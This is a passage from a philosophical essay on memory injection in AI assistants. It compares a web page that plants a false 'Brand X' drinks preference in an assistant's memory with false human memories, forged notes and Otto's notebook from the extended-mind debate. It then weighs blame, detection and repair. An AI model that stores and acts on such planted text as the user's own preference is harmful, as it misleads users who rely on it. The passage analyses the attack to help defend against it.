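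Some philosophers reject Barnett's conclusion because they think justification depends on how reliable a source is, whether or not the believer can tell. They would call the belief about vegetarianism justified and the one about Brand X unjustified. Barnett answers that their view allows treating two sources differently even when they look equally credible to the believer. The dispute makes little difference to a developer, since an agent can act only on differences it can detect.

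Barnett writes about diaries that people filled in themselves, so his case does not involve forgery. An attacker who edits a database forges the entry, whereas in memory injection the assistant or its memory manager writes it. The nearest human case is a person who writes down a stranger's words and later mistakes them for their own observation.

### Otto's notebook

The comparison with a diary assumes that the notes are outside the reader's mind. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, defends the opposite view, which he and David Chalmers first put forward in 1998. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes everything useful in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what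 memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

Clark sets three conditions for counting such a resource as part of someone's mind. The person must have it reliably available and typically use it, must more or less automatically accept what it contains, and must be able to get at the information easily. Otto's notebook meets all three, but Clark thinks looking things up on Google from a phone does not, because people do not automatically accept what they find.

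The obvious objection is that notes are not memory. On one version, Otto believes in advance only that the address is in his notebook, and he forms a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark replies that Inga could also be described as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto uses his notebook in the same way.

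Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raise two further objections. The first is that ink on paper has meaning only by convention, while brain states have meaning of their own. Clark replies that a person can solve a problem by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets, and those circles also have their meaning by convention. The second is that human memory follows regular patterns, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list, and that notebooks and photo albums are unlikely to share any. Clark thinks only research can show whether notebooks and brains have something in common at a more general level, and he suspects that processes within the brain differ from one another just as much.

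Studies of language models give Adams and Aizawa some support. As Zou notes, Cao and colleagues found no advantage for the first or last items when a GPT-4 model recalled a list. Zou's own agent recalled at least 93% of the list in every run that Zou could score, so it could not show such a pattern. Popple, in *The Write Kind of Memory*, adds that the notebook does not capture the way people remember, and so doubts that Otto's case is good evidence for an extended mind. A defender could reply that an agent's store is less static than Otto's notebook, because some systems merge and rewrite their entries. They could also point out that only an agent's fixed weights and its notes carry over between sessions, so if notes cannot be memory, the agent has no memory of its users.

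The notebook comparison also leaves open whose mind the attacker has altered. If the agent corresponds to Otto, its files meet Clark's conditions fairly well when the system loads them in every session, and less well when it has to search for them. If the user corresponds to Otto, the assistant's memory qualifies only if the user accepts what it provides without much thought.

The three conditions do not require the user ever to have agreed to an entry. If the user is treated as Otto, then someone who relied on the assistant heavily enough might, oddly, already count as preferring Brand X because of text on a web page. The 1998 version of the argument avoids this with a fourth condition: the person consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is there for that reason. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires this. They also asked, but did not answer, whether Otto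 would believe information that someone else had put in his notebook.

Carter and Palermos note in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* that legal and ethical accounts of assault often cover harm to whatever is responsible for a person's mental faculties. If a well-integrated device is partly responsible for those faculties, they argue, deliberately compromising it is plausibly an assault on the person as well as damage to property. They imagine a hacker disabling two people's laptops with the same malware. One laptop is new, and the other's owner has spent two years adapting it to their way of working. Only the second owner is a victim of assault on this argument.

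Carter and Palermos use a stricter test than Clark's for what counts as part of the mind. The person and the device must continuously affect each other, so a shopping list and phone numbers stored on a SIM card do not qualify. A list of saved memories that the user never opens looks more like the SIM card, but an assistant that someone works with all day, correcting it and adapting to it, might qualify.

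Critics can object that people can replace a device or restore its contents from a backup. Carter and Palermos answer that an attack on a bionic limb would be more than property damage even if the limb were replaceable. They accept that backups may remove the worry about present-day hardware, but think this moves the problem to people's online accounts and the backups themselves. Memory injection is an attack on an online account, and a backup made after the attack would contain the planted entry.

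They do not recommend that courts adopt the argument, and they acknowledge that no legal precedent treats harm to a device as assault. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights*, worries that rethinking mental privacy and integrity in the way Palermos's later book does could blur concepts that should remain separate. This concern seems fair for a planted drinks preference, which is very different from a physical attack.

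### One preference, three comparisons

In the drinks case, the assistant has a note that the user prefers Brand X, though the user has never expressed an opinion about it. Each comparison leads to different expectations about who is to blame, how anyone would find the error and how to correct it.

| | False memory | Forged or dictated note | Tampered notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | The person who made the suggestion; whoever remembers is sincere | The page's author, and whoever let outside text into the notes unmarked | The tamperer, who has wronged the notebook's owner |
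| Detection | Ask whoever remembers where the memory came from | Check the origin of the note | Compare the notebook with an earlier copy |
| Repair | Give reasons to doubt the memory | Remove the note and everything based on it | Restore the earlier copy |

The comparison with human false memory understates developers' responsibility. Developers design an assistant's memory and choose whether it records sources, whereas nobody designed human memory, and a misled witness is not at fault for having it. The comparison with notes makes this responsibility clearer because it separates writing an entry from reading it. An agent that follows an unmarked entry may be doing the best it can with what it has, but the system failed when it stored an advertiser's claim as the user's own preference.

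In the notebook comparison, the user has suffered an intrusion even if they never buy the drink. Carter and Palermos suggest that companies such as Google and Apple may have greater duties to their users if online accounts are part of who people are. But their argument about assault covers only intentional harm, so it might not apply to a marketing employee who installed a ready-made "Summarize with AI" button without reading its request.

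The comparison with human false memory is a poor guide to detecting injected memories. Asking the assistant where it learned about Brand X would probably not expose the error, because the memory systems that Bu and colleagues tested rarely labelled such entries correctly. A record of the note's origin would show that the claim came from a page, though someone would still have to decide whether the page was right.

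The notebook comparison is misleading here for a different reason. Otto cannot tell that someone has changed the address because he has forgotten it, whereas the user would recognise the error about Brand X on seeing it. Otto is more like a user whose assistant stores facts the user cannot check from memory, such as the dates of old medical treatments or the result of a price comparison the assistant made last month.

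In the drinks case, marking the preference as doubtful, the equivalent of what worked on people, would let the assistant ask before using it again. Deleting the preference is quicker, but the assistant may already have saved a record of recommending Brand X for the party, which would also need deleting. Restoring last month's memory would remove both, along with everything true the assistant had learned since.

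For most users, the note comparison is the most useful of the three because it leads to a record of sources and a search for later copies. It is less useful for people who cannot check the notes themselves. Carter and Palermos mention people with dementia or brain damage who use phones and social media accounts in place of their own memory. Someone who relied on an assistant in this way to know what they like to eat and drink might accept Brand X as their own preference, and asking them to confirm the entry would not protect them.
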